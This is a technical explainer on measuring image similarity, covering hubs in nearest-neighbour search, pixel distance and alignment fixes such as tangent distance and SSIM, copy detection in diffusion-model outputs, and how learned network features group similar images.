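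The cause is close to the blank-image effect. Measure every vector from the centre of the data. Two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

For a given query, ‖x‖² is the same for all candidates, so the candidate with the smallest ‖y‖² comes first, and it comes first for many other queries too. Radovanović and colleagues proved a version of this for independent, normally distributed coordinates. They compared two points that are closer to the centre than expected, each by a different fixed number of standard deviations. The gap between the two points' average distances to the rest of the data grows with the number of dimensions, at least beyond some number of dimensions. In a pixel collection the centre is the average image, which is usually blurry and nearly uniform, so the images likely to come first for many queries are flat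 ones of middling brightness.

In their simulations with 10,000 evenly scattered points and k = 5, the correlation between a point's count and its distance from the centre was −0.02 in 3 dimensions, −0.80 in 20 and −0.87 in 100. The skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.1 in 3 dimensions to 5.4 in 100.

Real data are less extreme. Across 50 data sets of measurements, gene activity and text, skewness correlated at 0.62 with the number of dimensions and at 0.80 with an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively fill. Shuffling the values within each column, which keeps every column's distribution but destroys the links between columns, made hubs much stronger in most of the high-dimensional sets. In one set, with 240 numbers per item, skewness rose from 1.0 to 3.1. Correlations between pixels should therefore reduce this problem too. In clustered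 data, the hubs tended to lie near the centres of their own clusters, where they are less likely to be unrelated to the query.

### Hubs in learned features

Replacing pixels with a network's features doesn't remove hubs. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) computed feature vectors for four image collections with two older networks, VGG16 and Inception v3, and two successors of DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They counted how often each image appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other images. Without hubs, the most popular 1% of images would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average image, and fewer than 1% of images would never appear.

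| Network | Numbers per image | Top 1% of images, relative to average | Images that never appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 9.8 to 16.6 times | 20–31% |
| Inception v3 | 2,048 | 5.7 to 12.9 times | 20–28% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4 to 6.5 times | 10–14% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0 to 10.1 times | 20–26% |

Even in the mildest case, DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs, a tenth of the images never appeared in another image's top five.

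Like earlier work, Salvy and colleagues attribute hubs to uneven density. A point's neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are denser, so points in dense regions appear more often among other points' nearest neighbours. Points spread evenly over a sphere have uniform density, and they produced no hubs in a 32-dimensional simulation. Scaling all feature vectors to length 1 puts them on a sphere and makes L2 distance rank neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity, but real features don't spread evenly over that sphere. Averaged over all of Salvy and colleagues' tests, which included one music collection, scaling reduced the figure for the top 1% only from 8.8 to 6.0.

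The iterative contextual dissimilarity measure, a correction from image retrieval, worked better. It multiplies the distance between images i and j by μ̄ / √(μᵢμⱼ), where μᵢ is the average distance from image i to its nearest neighbours and μ̄ is the mean of these averages. This increases distances to images in crowded regions and reduces distances to isolated ones. After ten repetitions the averages were almost equal, the figure for the top 1% fell to 1.7, and almost no images were left out.

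Evening out how often each image appears as a neighbour doesn't guarantee that neighbours look alike, but one example suggests it can help. In a comparison of real and generated bedrooms using DINOv2 features, one generated picture fell within the neighbourhoods of 64 real photographs. With a version of the correction adapted to generated images, it fell within only 4, and these resembled it more than the original 64 did on average.

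## When is pixel distance good enough, and how far can alignment repair it?

Pixel distance works when corresponding content sits at corresponding pixels. If a subject's left eye is at the same row and column in both pictures, and everything else lines up too, the correlation between the pictures is close to 1 and no blank or foggy picture can be closer than the true match. Some collections are already aligned because of how people made them, while others need software to align them.

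### Collections that are already aligned

The makers of MNIST scaled each handwritten digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, then put its centre of mass in the middle of a 28-by-28 frame. The background is empty and most strokes are a few pixels wide, so two similar 4s still overlap if one is shifted by a pixel. With 60,000 training digits, there is usually a similarly shaped 4 to match. In *MNIST handwritten digit database*, LeCun lists an error rate of 5.0% on the test digits for a vote among the nearest neighbours by plain L2 distance, compared with 12.0% for a simple linear classifier, which gives every pixel a fixed weight for each digit.

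Medical scans can also be aligned through registration, in which software moves, turns and stretches each scan to fit a standard template. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, registered 2,583 brain scans and took one slice of 112 by 136 pixels from each. They trained an image generator on most of the slices, under conditions that encourage memorising. Three experts then labelled 8,780 pairs of real and generated slices as exact duplicates, near-duplicates or unrelated, and the researchers checked how well several measures reproduced the labels. They ran this check once on aligned pairs and once after random flips, slight rotations and contrast changes, none of which alters the anatomy.

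The table gives macro F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the three labels (100% is perfect). SSIM is the local-structure score from the last section. SSCD is a network trained on ordinary photographs to recognise edited copies. DeepSSIM++ is the researchers' own network, trained on such scans to predict SSIM after alignment.

| Measure | Aligned pairs | Perturbed pairs |
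|---|---|---|
| L2 | 81.6% | 31.1% |
| SSIM | 93.9% | 29.5% |
| SSCD | 66.2% | 41.8% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 84.8% | 81.4% |

On aligned scans, both pixel measures beat SSCD by a wide margin. On perturbed scans, L2 still labelled 99.8% of the unrelated pairs correctly, but it recognised only 1.6% of the exact duplicates. Misalignment makes pixel distance miss copies far more often than it makes it match unrelated images. A mirror flip is a severe change for any pixel measure, so slight rotations alone would probably have caused fewer misses.

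Pictures from a fixed camera are already aligned, because everything that doesn't move stays on the same pixels. If sensor noise has a standard deviation of 3 levels, two frames of an unchanged car park have a mean squared difference of 2 × 9 = 18. A car that covers 1% of the frame and differs from the tarmac by 60 levels adds 36, which is easy to detect. But a cloud that darkens the whole scene by 10 levels adds 100, so pixel distance is good enough here only if the software also corrects for changes in light.

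Near-duplicates, such as a photograph and its recompressed copy, are aligned because they come from one file. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025), in *LCMem*, degraded faces, chest X-rays, CT scans and skin photographs by blur, noise, rotation, compression and changes of brightness and contrast. They set each measure's cut-off so that it would wrongly flag 5% of new images, then counted how many degraded copies it caught:

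- MSE caught 33.5% and SSIM 40.8%.
- Normalised cross-correlation caught 56.2%. This is the correlation ρ from the earlier formulas, so it ignores overall brightness and contrast, and a faded image gains nothing from being faded.
- SSCD caught 48.7%, DINOv2 17.0% and CLIP 4.7%.

So a pixel measure that adds one subtraction and one division to L2 outperformed several large networks on this task. But it is no use for looser matches. When the second picture was a different photograph of the same person or patient, MSE caught 2.9% and SSCD 2.8%.

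### Copy detection in generated images

A generator that has memorised a picture can reproduce it in place and at the same size, which suits pixel distance. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a normalised form of L2:

ℓ₂(a, b) = √[ Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d ]

Here d is the number of values in the image, each between 0 and 1, so the result is roughly the typical difference per value. Saving a picture as a JPEG of quality 50 changes it by about 0.02. For Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator with outputs of 512 by 512 pixels, a generated image counted as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training image. This rule found 94 copies, and inspection by eye found 13 more.

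"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" found that plain L2 distance failed when comparing generated images with one another, because many pairs scored as similar merely for having grey backgrounds. The paper therefore cuts each image into 16 tiles of 128 by 128 pixels, measures the L2 distance between corresponding tiles, and keeps the largest value. Suppose two photographs show different products on the same grey background, and the products fill 3 of the 16 tiles, where every pixel value differs by 0.3. The whole-image distance is √(3/16 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.13, which would pass as a copy at a cut-off of 0.15. The largest tile distance is 0.3, which would not. With this measure, two images count as copies only if every tile matches closely.

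CIFAR-10 needed a different correction. Even with a strict cut-off of 0.05, nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies or green landscapes. SSIM and the distance between CLIP features didn't reliably pick out the real copies either. Nasr and colleagues instead compared the distance to the nearest training image x with the distances to the 50 nearest ones:

ratio = ℓ₂(x̂, x) / (0.5 × average ℓ₂ from x̂ to its 50 nearest training images)

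In one example, a generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other skies were about as close. A generated car was 0.07 from its nearest, and almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away, so only the car was unusually close to one particular picture. Dividing each nearest distance by half the average distance to the 50 nearest neighbours shows the difference. If those averages were 0.065 for the sky and 0.2 for the car, the ratios would be 1.8 and 0.7. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* deals with the same problem in two stages, first retrieving the 50 nearest training images by pixel distance, then checking whether the nearest is also unusually close in a network's features.

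Comparing every pair of images pixel by pixel becomes impractical as a dataset grows. Stable Diffusion's training set held 160 million images of 786,432 numbers each, so Nasr and colleagues looked for duplicates by comparing CLIP vectors of 512 numbers. Cropping adds to the work, because the model was trained on random square crops of oblong pictures and a pixel check has to try every position of the square. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, uses both pixels and learned features. It keeps the tile distance for comparing generated images, but uses SSCD to find near-duplicates in the training data. Removing them cut the number of potentially memorised examples fivefold.

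All these pixel tests look for a copy of the whole picture. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) defined replication more broadly, as any object or background that appears identically in a training image apart from minor changes such as flips or blur. They compared ten feature extractors on ten search tasks, scoring each by mean average precision, which is 100 if every correct match comes first. On a task where they cut out an object or background, altered it and pasted it into another photograph, SSCD scored 67.0 and CLIP 20.4. On a task of finding other photographs of the same Paris landmark, CLIP scored 68.9 and SSCD 45.8. Features that are good at finding the same subject can therefore be poor at finding a copy.

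A single similarity score for the whole image works badly when a generator combines pieces of different images. If a generated picture takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, it should be close to both, but a true distance would then force the two unrelated photographs to be fairly close to each other. Somepalli and colleagues avoid this by splitting each feature vector into chunks, comparing corresponding chunks and keeping the highest similarity, so one matching part is enough. The tile distance keeps the worst match instead, so it accepts a picture only if every part matches.

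Somepalli and colleagues generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion and found that 1.88% had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training image. Copying was common among those. They searched only 12 million images, under 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate is probably higher. More recent evidence suggests that pixel tests would have missed most such cases. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, generated 1,826 images from prompts known to trigger memorised pictures. Only 39 (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and most instead reproduced the layout of the original.

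Learned detectors still require a choice of similarity threshold. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) labels a generated image as memorised if its SSCD similarity is above 0.9 and as new if it is below 0.5, and sets aside the rest. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) reports that SSCD often finds a plausible source but gives its top few candidates similar scores, which makes any threshold less decisive. A method that matches corner-like points, a measure built on network features, and SSIM each ranked a different one of these candidates first.

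### Testing a whole model for data-copying

Instead of setting a cut-off, one can ask whether generated images lie closer to the training set than fresh real images do. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned this into a statistical test with three sets of images: the training set, n held-out real images and m generated ones. It works as follows:

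1. For every held-out and every generated image, measure the distance to its nearest training image.
2. Take all mn pairs of one generated and one held-out image, and count the pairs in which the generated image is farther from the training set. Call the count U.
3. If the generator matches the real distribution, U should be about mn/2. Compute Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

A Z far below 0 indicates copying, and one far above 0 indicates a model that fits the data poorly. With 100 images of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs. If the generated image is farther away in only 3,500 of them, Z = (3,500 − 5,000) / 409 ≈ −3.7, which would almost never happen by chance. A model can copy in one region and fit poorly in another, so Meehan and colleagues also divide the images into clusters, compute Z in each and average the results.

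They compressed MNIST digits and the features of ImageNet photographs to 64 numbers each and measured distances between those, because L2 distance between pixels does not match perceived similarity. The same test now appears outside photography, for example in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025).

Majhi and Bagchi show that a low Z doesn't require copying. They drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution. They then tested a model that had seen neither set but sampled closer to the centre, with 0.7 times the spread, and got a Z of −9.8. Such a model's samples lie nearer to all real data, because real data are densest in the middle. This may also explain one of the 2020 results. Meehan and colleagues found that samples from BigGAN, a generator with a setting that trades variety for quality, were too close to the training images until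 variety was near its maximum.

Majhi and Bagchi's own test pools the training and held-out images, deals them at random into two new sets of the same size, and recomputes the statistic, 199 times over. A model that never saw the training images has no reason to prefer them to held-out images from the same source, so the real split should look like any random one. The choice of statistic matters as well. On small generators trained on CIFAR-10, 4 of which copied and 24 of which essentially did not, they found the following:

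| Test | Copiers detected | Non-copiers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Z, judged in the original way | 4 of 4 | 10 of 24 |
| Z, with random relabelling | 4 of 4 | 5 of 24 |
| Share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image, with relabelling | 4 of 4 | 7 of 24 |
| Count of near-duplicates, with relabelling | 4 of 4 | 0 of 24 |

The near-duplicate count is the number of samples that lie very close to a training image minus the number that lie very close to a held-out one. "Very close" means within a quarter of the typical gap between neighbouring real images. When the researchers planted 10 slightly noisy copies among 500 samples, the count detected them in every trial, while the statistic based on nearest images needed about 50 copies. The count used pixel distance, which is dependable at such short range because only an aligned copy gets that close.

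Stable Diffusion's copies rarely match the originals in pixels, so individual images were tested with SSCD. Comparing each suspected image with random images raised 596 false alarms among 2,365 pictures that the model had not memorised, because an image generated from a picture's caption will resemble that picture more than a random one. A better baseline was the similarity between unmemorised pictures and the images generated from their own captions. With that baseline, the test identified 36 of 61 known memorised images, and about 5% of the images it selected were expected to be false alarms.

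### How much each repair helped on digits

Several methods try to align images, as pixel distance requires, or to make alignment matter less. LeCun's list gives their results on MNIST. Deskewing shifts the rows of a digit sideways until a slanted stroke is upright, and L3 distance cubes the pixel differences instead of squaring them.

| Nearest-neighbour method | Test error |
|---|---|
| L2, no preparation | 5.0% |
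| L2, deskewing | 2.4% |
| L2, deskewing, noise removal and blurring | 1.80% |
| L3, deskewing, noise removal and blurring | 1.73% |
| The same, allowing shifts of one pixel | 1.33% |
| The same, allowing shifts of two pixels | 1.22% |
| Tangent distance, on digits shrunk to 16 by 16 | 1.1% |
| Small separate movements of each pixel | 0.54% |

Different teams obtained these figures, so the gap between two rows isn't due to one step alone. Still, allowing for misalignment removed about nine tenths of the errors without any learned features.

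### Blurring or shrinking first

Small shifts add distance mainly through fine detail, which blurring removes. A blur therefore removes most of the distance caused by shifts up to about its own width, by noise, and by small differences in texture. Shrinking the images has the same effect and also reduces computation. Going from 512 by 512 pixels to 32 by 32 leaves 1/256 as many pixels to compare.

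Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2007) report in *Tiny images* that people recognise scenes about as well from 32-by-32 colour images as from images of several megapixels. But L2 distance between images this small compares their broad patterns of light and dark, so the background can decide the ranking. For example, a blurred dog on grass can be closer to a blurred cow on grass than to a blurred dog on a sofa.

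### Searching over shifts and warps

A more direct repair is to try many alignments and keep the best:

d(x, y) = min over s of ‖x − yₛ‖

where yₛ is y shifted by s. This absorbs any shift within the range searched. Trying all shifts of up to w pixels in each direction takes (2w + 1)² comparisons instead of one, which is 25 for w = 2 and 1,681 for w = 20. Adding rotations and scales multiplies the count again.

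Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images* (2008), made such a search practical by keeping the images small. They collected 79,302,017 pictures from the web at 32 by 32 pixels, each loosely labelled with one of 75,062 English nouns, and gave them all the same mean and contrast. Besides plain L2, they used a distance that moves, scales or mirrors the whole picture to improve the match, and another that then also moves each pixel within a 5 by 5 window to find its best match. That last step takes 25 comparisons per pixel, which is feasible only for tiny images. They labelled a new picture by a vote among its nearest neighbours. For people, who appear in many web pictures, this worked about as well as purpose-built detectors.

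A larger collection reduces the need for alignment because, with enough pictures, one will already show a similar subject in a similar position. As a rough calculation, if images were spread evenly over D dimensions, the distance to the nearest one would shrink in proportion to n^(−1/D) as the number of images n grew. Going from 100,000 images to 79 million would then halve the distance if D were 10, but cut it by only 28% if D were 20. So size helps most with common, simple arrangements, such as a face in the middle of the frame, and only if any similar picture will do. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Theis and colleagues, where the aim was to find one particular source image, a larger collection made errors more likely.

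MIT withdrew the dataset in 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that its labels included racist and misogynist slurs. The collectors had taken the nouns automatically from WordNet, a dictionary database. They said the images were too numerous and too small to check by eye, and asked people to delete their copies.

Searching for the best alignment can also lower the distance to wrong candidates, since they get the same number of chances to match. The problem is especially severe when every pixel can move separately. Every 5-by-5 window of a black-and-white checkerboard contains both black and white pixels, so if each pixel can match any pixel in such a window, the checkerboard matches any black-and-white picture at a distance of zero. Successful methods that move pixels separately therefore match edges or neighbouring pixels as well as brightness, or limit how differently adjacent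 pixels can move.

### Tangent distance

Patrice Simard and colleagues devised tangent distance in the early 1990s to read handwritten characters without trying every shift and rotation. A slightly shifted image is approximately the original plus a multiple of a fixed "tangent" image t, which records how each pixel changes as the shift begins. The possible shifts therefore form a straight line through x, and the distance from y to that line has a simple formula:

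d² = ‖y − x‖² − ⟨y − x, t⟩² / ‖t‖²

Take a row of seven pixels, x = (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0). Estimating each pixel's change from its two neighbours gives t = (−0.5, −1, 0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) for a shift to the right. If y is x shifted by one pixel, (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0), then:

- The squared L2 distance is 4.
- The inner product ⟨y − x, t⟩ is 2.5 and ‖t‖² is also 2.5, so the best multiple of t is exactly 1, which is the true shift.
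- The squared tangent distance is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

For a three-pixel shift, the squared L2 distance is 12 and the tangent distance is still 11.9. Tangent distance approximates the path of a shifting image with a straight line, which is accurate only for small shifts. Blurring both images first keeps the approximation accurate for larger shifts.

The full method uses tangents for shifts, rotation, scaling, shearing and pen-stroke thickness, and can apply them to both images. With seven tangents for the query alone, each comparison takes about eight inner products instead of one, plus a little algebra. This is far less computation than searching all combinations of these changes, and the method outperformed every other system the team tested on postal and census-style characters. It suits digits because their variations are small and people can list them in advance. Changes such as a turned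 head or a moved leg are too large and varied for this.

### Gaussian-weighted distance

In the formula for L2 distance, each pixel difference multiplies only itself. Wang, Zhang and Feng proposed in 2005 to let it multiply its neighbours' differences too, with a weight that falls as the gap between the pixels grows:

d²(x, y) = (1 / 2πσ²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−|Pᵢ − Pⱼ|² / 2σ²) (xᵢ − yᵢ)(xⱼ − yⱼ)

|Pᵢ − Pⱼ| is the distance between pixels i and j on the grid, and σ sets how far the influence reaches. When a line moves by one column, a negative difference lands beside a positive one, and their product lowers the total. For the thin vertical line, the squared distance after a shift of k columns is 1 − exp(−k²/2σ²) of what it would be for two lines far apart. With σ = 1 that is 39% for one column, 86% for two and 99% for three. Plain L2 gives 100% for all of them. A blank image stands at 50%, so it no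 longer beats a line shifted by one column, though it still beats one shifted by two.

Because the weights depend only on the gap between two pixels, this distance equals the ordinary L2 distance between the two images after each is blurred with a Gaussian of width σ/√2, apart from effects at the image border. The method therefore needs only one blur per image, after which any software for L2 search works. Like any blur, it absorbs small shifts and deformations in any direction, but a large σ erases the detail that distinguishes similar things.

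### SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of two images and averages the results. For one window, with means μₓ and μᵧ, standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ and covariance σₓᵧ, it is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The constants, usually C₁ = 6.5 and C₂ = 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, prevent division by very small numbers. Identical windows score 1. The μ terms compare brightness, and the others compare contrast and pattern.

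This removes the advantage of flat images. In the earlier example, where a foggy field beat a second shot of the same scene, treating each picture as a single window gives the second shot a score of (2 × 0.4 × 2,500 + 58.5) / (5,000 + 58.5) ≈ 0.41 and the foggy field about 0.02. SSIM also tolerates moderate changes in brightness and contrast.

SSIM doesn't tolerate shifts, because it still compares each window with the window in the same place. Ghildyal and Liu found that shifting 64 by 64 pixel images by one pixel changed which of two images was closer by SSIM in 13.1% of cases, slightly more often than by L2. A three-pixel shift did so in 32.7% of cases. SSIM also agreed with people's choices about as often as L2 did, 63.1% of the time against 62.9%.

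SSIM is also slow for large searches. Scardace and colleagues needed nearly 48 hours to compute it for about 200 million pairs of brain slices with a single process, and about 90 minutes on a graphics processor. Their network turned each slice into 256 numbers, and comparing all the pairs then took about five seconds. L2 distance on pixels also takes much less time than SSIM, because it reduces to lengths and inner products, which computers calculate in bulk.

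### Two different dogs

All of these repairs assume that the two pictures show the same thing, slightly moved or altered, which isn't true of two different dogs. Suppose that a warp could place a white poodle exactly over a black Labrador, with each filling 30% of the frame and the backgrounds identical. If their brightnesses are 200 and 40, the mean squared difference is 0.3 × 160² = 7,680. Comparing the Labrador with a black cat of brightness 45 that fills the same area gives only 7.5. Blurring and Gaussian weighting leave large areas like these almost unchanged, and tangent distance corrects only for movements, which the warp has already made.

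Correcting for brightness and contrast doesn't help either. On a floor of brightness 120, the poodle is 80 levels lighter than the floor and the Labrador 80 levels darker, so the correlation between the two pictures is −1, and SSIM is negative wherever a window crosses the outline. A warp that could also change colours, coats and proportions enough to match any dog to any other would match a dog to the cat too.

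## How does a learned feature space bring similar images together?

Alignment, blurring and SSIM all failed on the white poodle and the black Labrador because they still compare brightness at matching places. A neural network can turn each picture into numbers, called features, that depend much less on brightness or position. A feature might measure how strongly a muzzle or a paw appears anywhere in the frame, though few real features are so easy to name. Two pictures of dogs can therefore have similar feature vectors while sharing hardly any pixel values. The network's design removes much of the information about position, and training determines which other differences shrink.

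### How a network discards position

The simplest case is a convolutional network. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The first layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. The total is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The layer repeats this across the image with the same weights, which gives a map of where the pattern occurs.

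A filter with weights (−1, 1) responds positively to a step from dark to light. Applied to a row of seven pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), it gives the responses (0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0). Many networks replace negative responses with zero, which leaves (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). If the bright bar moves one pixel to the right, the result becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance between the two results is 2, the same as between the two rows of pixels, because the response moves with the bar.

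Pooling removes this difference by replacing a group of neighbouring responses with one number, usually their maximum or average. Over the whole row, both maps have a maximum of 1 and an average of 1/6. The pooled number shows how strongly a dark-to-light step occurs, but not where.

Deep networks bring similar images together in stages. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes an eight-layer network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, most of which came to respond to stripes of a particular width and angle or to blobs of colour. The layer moves each filter four pixels at a time, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a map of 55 by 55 responses per filter. Pooling layers then keep the strongest response in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood and move two places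 at a time, which shrinks the maps to 27 by 27 and then 13 by 13. The last hidden layer outputs 4,096 numbers that are not arranged in a map. Those numbers could still encode position, but a network trained to name objects gains little from encoding it.

### The stripes again

By pixel distance, no image was farther from the wide stripes than the same stripes shifted by four columns. Two hand-made features are enough to reverse that. They measure how much striping of period 8 and of period 4 a picture contains, which engineers call the energy at each period. For period 8, take eight neighbouring columns x₀ to x₇ and compare them with a cosine wave and a sine wave of that length:

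c = Σ xⱼ cos(2πj/8),  s = Σ xⱼ sin(2πj/8),  energy = c² + s²

- For the original stripes, c = 2 and s ≈ 4.83, so the energy is about 27.3.
- After a shift of one column, c = −2 and s ≈ 4.83, and the energy is again 27.3.
- After a shift of four columns, c = −2 and s ≈ −4.83, with the same energy.

Each one-column shift rotates the point (c, s) by 45 degrees around a circle. The energy is the squared radius of that circle, so shifting doesn't change it. Dividing the energy by 27.3 gives the wide stripes a value of 1, and the same steps at period 4 give the narrow stripes a value of 1. Neither pattern has any energy at the other's period.

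| Image | Energy at period 8 | Energy at period 4 | Squared feature distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide stripes, shifted by any amount | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank grey | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stripes half as wide | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every shifted copy is now closer than any other image in the table. But the blank image is still closer than the narrow stripes, so L2 distance between features can favour blank images, as it does between pixels. These features also can't distinguish the shifted copies from one another, which would be a problem in a search for exact duplicates.

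### Training decides which other differences shrink

Whether two images of dogs end up near each other depends on the network's weights, which training adjusts to reduce errors on some task. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with random weights agreed with people's judgments of similarity much less than trained networks did.

Many networks learn from class labels. The final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer, so two pictures with the same label need vectors that both score highly for it. Differences within a class, such as pose, background and lighting, therefore tend to shrink. Which differences remain depends on the classes. Training teaches the network to separate poodles from Labradors if each breed is a class, but need not if both are labelled "dog". Krizhevsky and colleagues also built in some invariances by hand, training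 on random crops, mirror images and copies with altered colour intensities, all with the original label. The colour changes alone lowered the error rate by more than one percentage point.

The DINO family needs no labels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) train a network mainly by matching different crops of the same image. They take two large crops and eight small ones from each image. A "student" network processes the crops, and a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the student's, processes only the large ones. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another. A crop of a dog's ear therefore has to give roughly the same output as a crop of the whole dog, which makes the features insensitive to framing, zoom and position.

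A network that gave the same output for every picture would perfectly match different views of the same picture, so the method also forces the outputs to differ across images. An additional loss term spreads the feature vectors evenly, though DINOv3 features still had strong hubs (images that are near neighbors of unusually many others) in the tests by Salvy and colleagues. Because training matches each picture only with views of itself, the features can keep details that distinguish one church from another.

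CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on captioned images, so that a picture's vector has a high cosine similarity to its own caption's vector and a low one to the vectors of other captions. Two photographs that people would both caption "a dog on a beach" end up close together, even if the dogs and the beaches differ. The training does little to preserve details that captions rarely mention, such as the exact viewpoint or which of two similar mugs is on the table.

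Some training objectives don't help bring similar images together. An autoencoder learns to compress a picture and rebuild it, and Krizhevsky and colleagues note that searches based on autoencoders for raw pixels tend to return pictures with similar patterns of edges, whatever they show. Learned representations can even do worse than pixels. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) reports that a nearest-neighbour search on the raw pixels of MNIST digits gave the right label 97.5% of the time, and that sparse codes, which describe each image as a combination of a few learned patterns, made the results worse. The paper's explanation is that such a search needs a representation that is insensitive to shifts and small deformations.

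The choice of training images also matters. Siméoni and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered web images and another on a selection that balanced the kinds of content. The balanced selection raised the score for finding photographs of the same Paris landmark from 63.3 to 85.2. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell slightly, from 80.1% to 79.4%.

### Which layer, and which vector?

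The feature vector can come from any layer of a trained network. The first layer of the 2012 network has 290,400 numbers, almost twice as many as the picture itself, and they describe edges and colours at particular places. Its last hidden layer has 4,096, which relate more to the whole object. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) uses the last hidden layer because earlier ones require more computation and may not capture what a picture shows. An early layer is better for comparing textures or sharpness.

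Most current networks, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and many versions of CLIP, are vision transformers. They cut the picture into squares of, say, 14 or 16 pixels and compute a vector for each, and every layer lets these vectors exchange information. An extra vector, the class token, belongs to no square and collects a summary of the whole picture. A user can search with the class token or with the average of the squares' vectors. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) compares the two for DINOv2, using the labels of the nearest neighbours to classify each image:

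| Collection | Class token | Average over squares |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet | 81.9% | 74.3% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 94.5% | 76.1% |
| Textures | 76.8% | 77.1% |

Averaging gives every square the same weight. That suits textures, which fill the frame, but if a cat fills a tenth of a photograph, nine tenths of the average comes from the background. This probably explains the large gap for breeds.

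### Comparing features by position, by average or in sorted order

Many perceptual metrics instead skip pooling and compare two feature maps position by position. Suppose a filter gives the responses (0, 0, 0, 4) at four positions of the query. One candidate shows the same pattern at a different position, (0, 4, 0, 0), and another has a faint response everywhere, (1, 1, 1, 1).

- Position by position, the squared distances are 32 for the moved pattern and 12 for the faint one, so the wrong candidate is closer.
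- The average is 1 in all three cases, so both distances are 0 and the comparison can't separate the candidates.
- Sorting the responses from largest to smallest gives (4, 0, 0, 0) for both the query and the moved pattern. The distances are 0 and 12, so the right candidate is closer.

Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested these three comparisons on small handmade images designed to make them fail. They altered the images in four ways: swapping black and white, rotating the picture, moving a detailed region across a plain background, and adding a "colour stain". For the stains, they kept the detailed region roughly the same but changed the background colour, sometimes adding blotches. A measure passed if it rated the altered image closer to the original than every reference image was. For the first three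 groups, the references were six plain colours and random coloured pixels. For the stains, each pair had its own reference, with the old background but a different detailed region. The table gives the range over three networks trained on ImageNet labels.

| Comparison | Black and white swapped | Rotated | Region moved | Colour stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel L2 | None | 17 of 30 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
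| Features by position | 10–11 of 11 | 6–20 of 30 | 0 of 5 | 3–5 of 5 |
| Averaged features | 10–11 of 11 | 28–30 of 30 | 5 of 5 | 1–3 of 5 |
| Sorted features | 11 of 11 | 28–30 of 30 | 5 of 5 | 2–4 of 5 |

All the feature distances handled swapped colours because many filters respond to an edge whichever side is darker. But comparing features by position failed every test with a moved region, as pixel distance did, because even in late layers strong responses stayed near the part of the image that caused them. Averaging over positions fixed this but did badly on the stains, where a changed background adds many responses that outweigh those from a small object. Adding the positional distance to the averaged or sorted one didn't combine their strengths, since the positional part dominated the sum.

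There were only five tests for moved regions and five for stains, and the pictures were much plainer than photographs. The results are better evidence of how each comparison fails than of how often it would fail in practice.

### Cosine similarity or L2 distance?

If the wide stripes fade to half their contrast, their energy falls to a quarter, and the feature vector changes from (1, 0) to (0.25, 0). The squared L2 distance from the original is then 0.56, but the cosine similarity is still 1. Cosine similarity therefore suits searches where the overall strength of the responses shouldn't matter. It is unreliable for nearly blank pictures, whose vectors are so short that noise determines their direction, and it is undefined for (0, 0).

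When Sjögren and colleagues scaled the responses at each position to length 1, rotated images became easier to match. But every feature distance then did poorly on the colour stains, perhaps because scaling gives faint responses in plain areas as much weight as strong ones.

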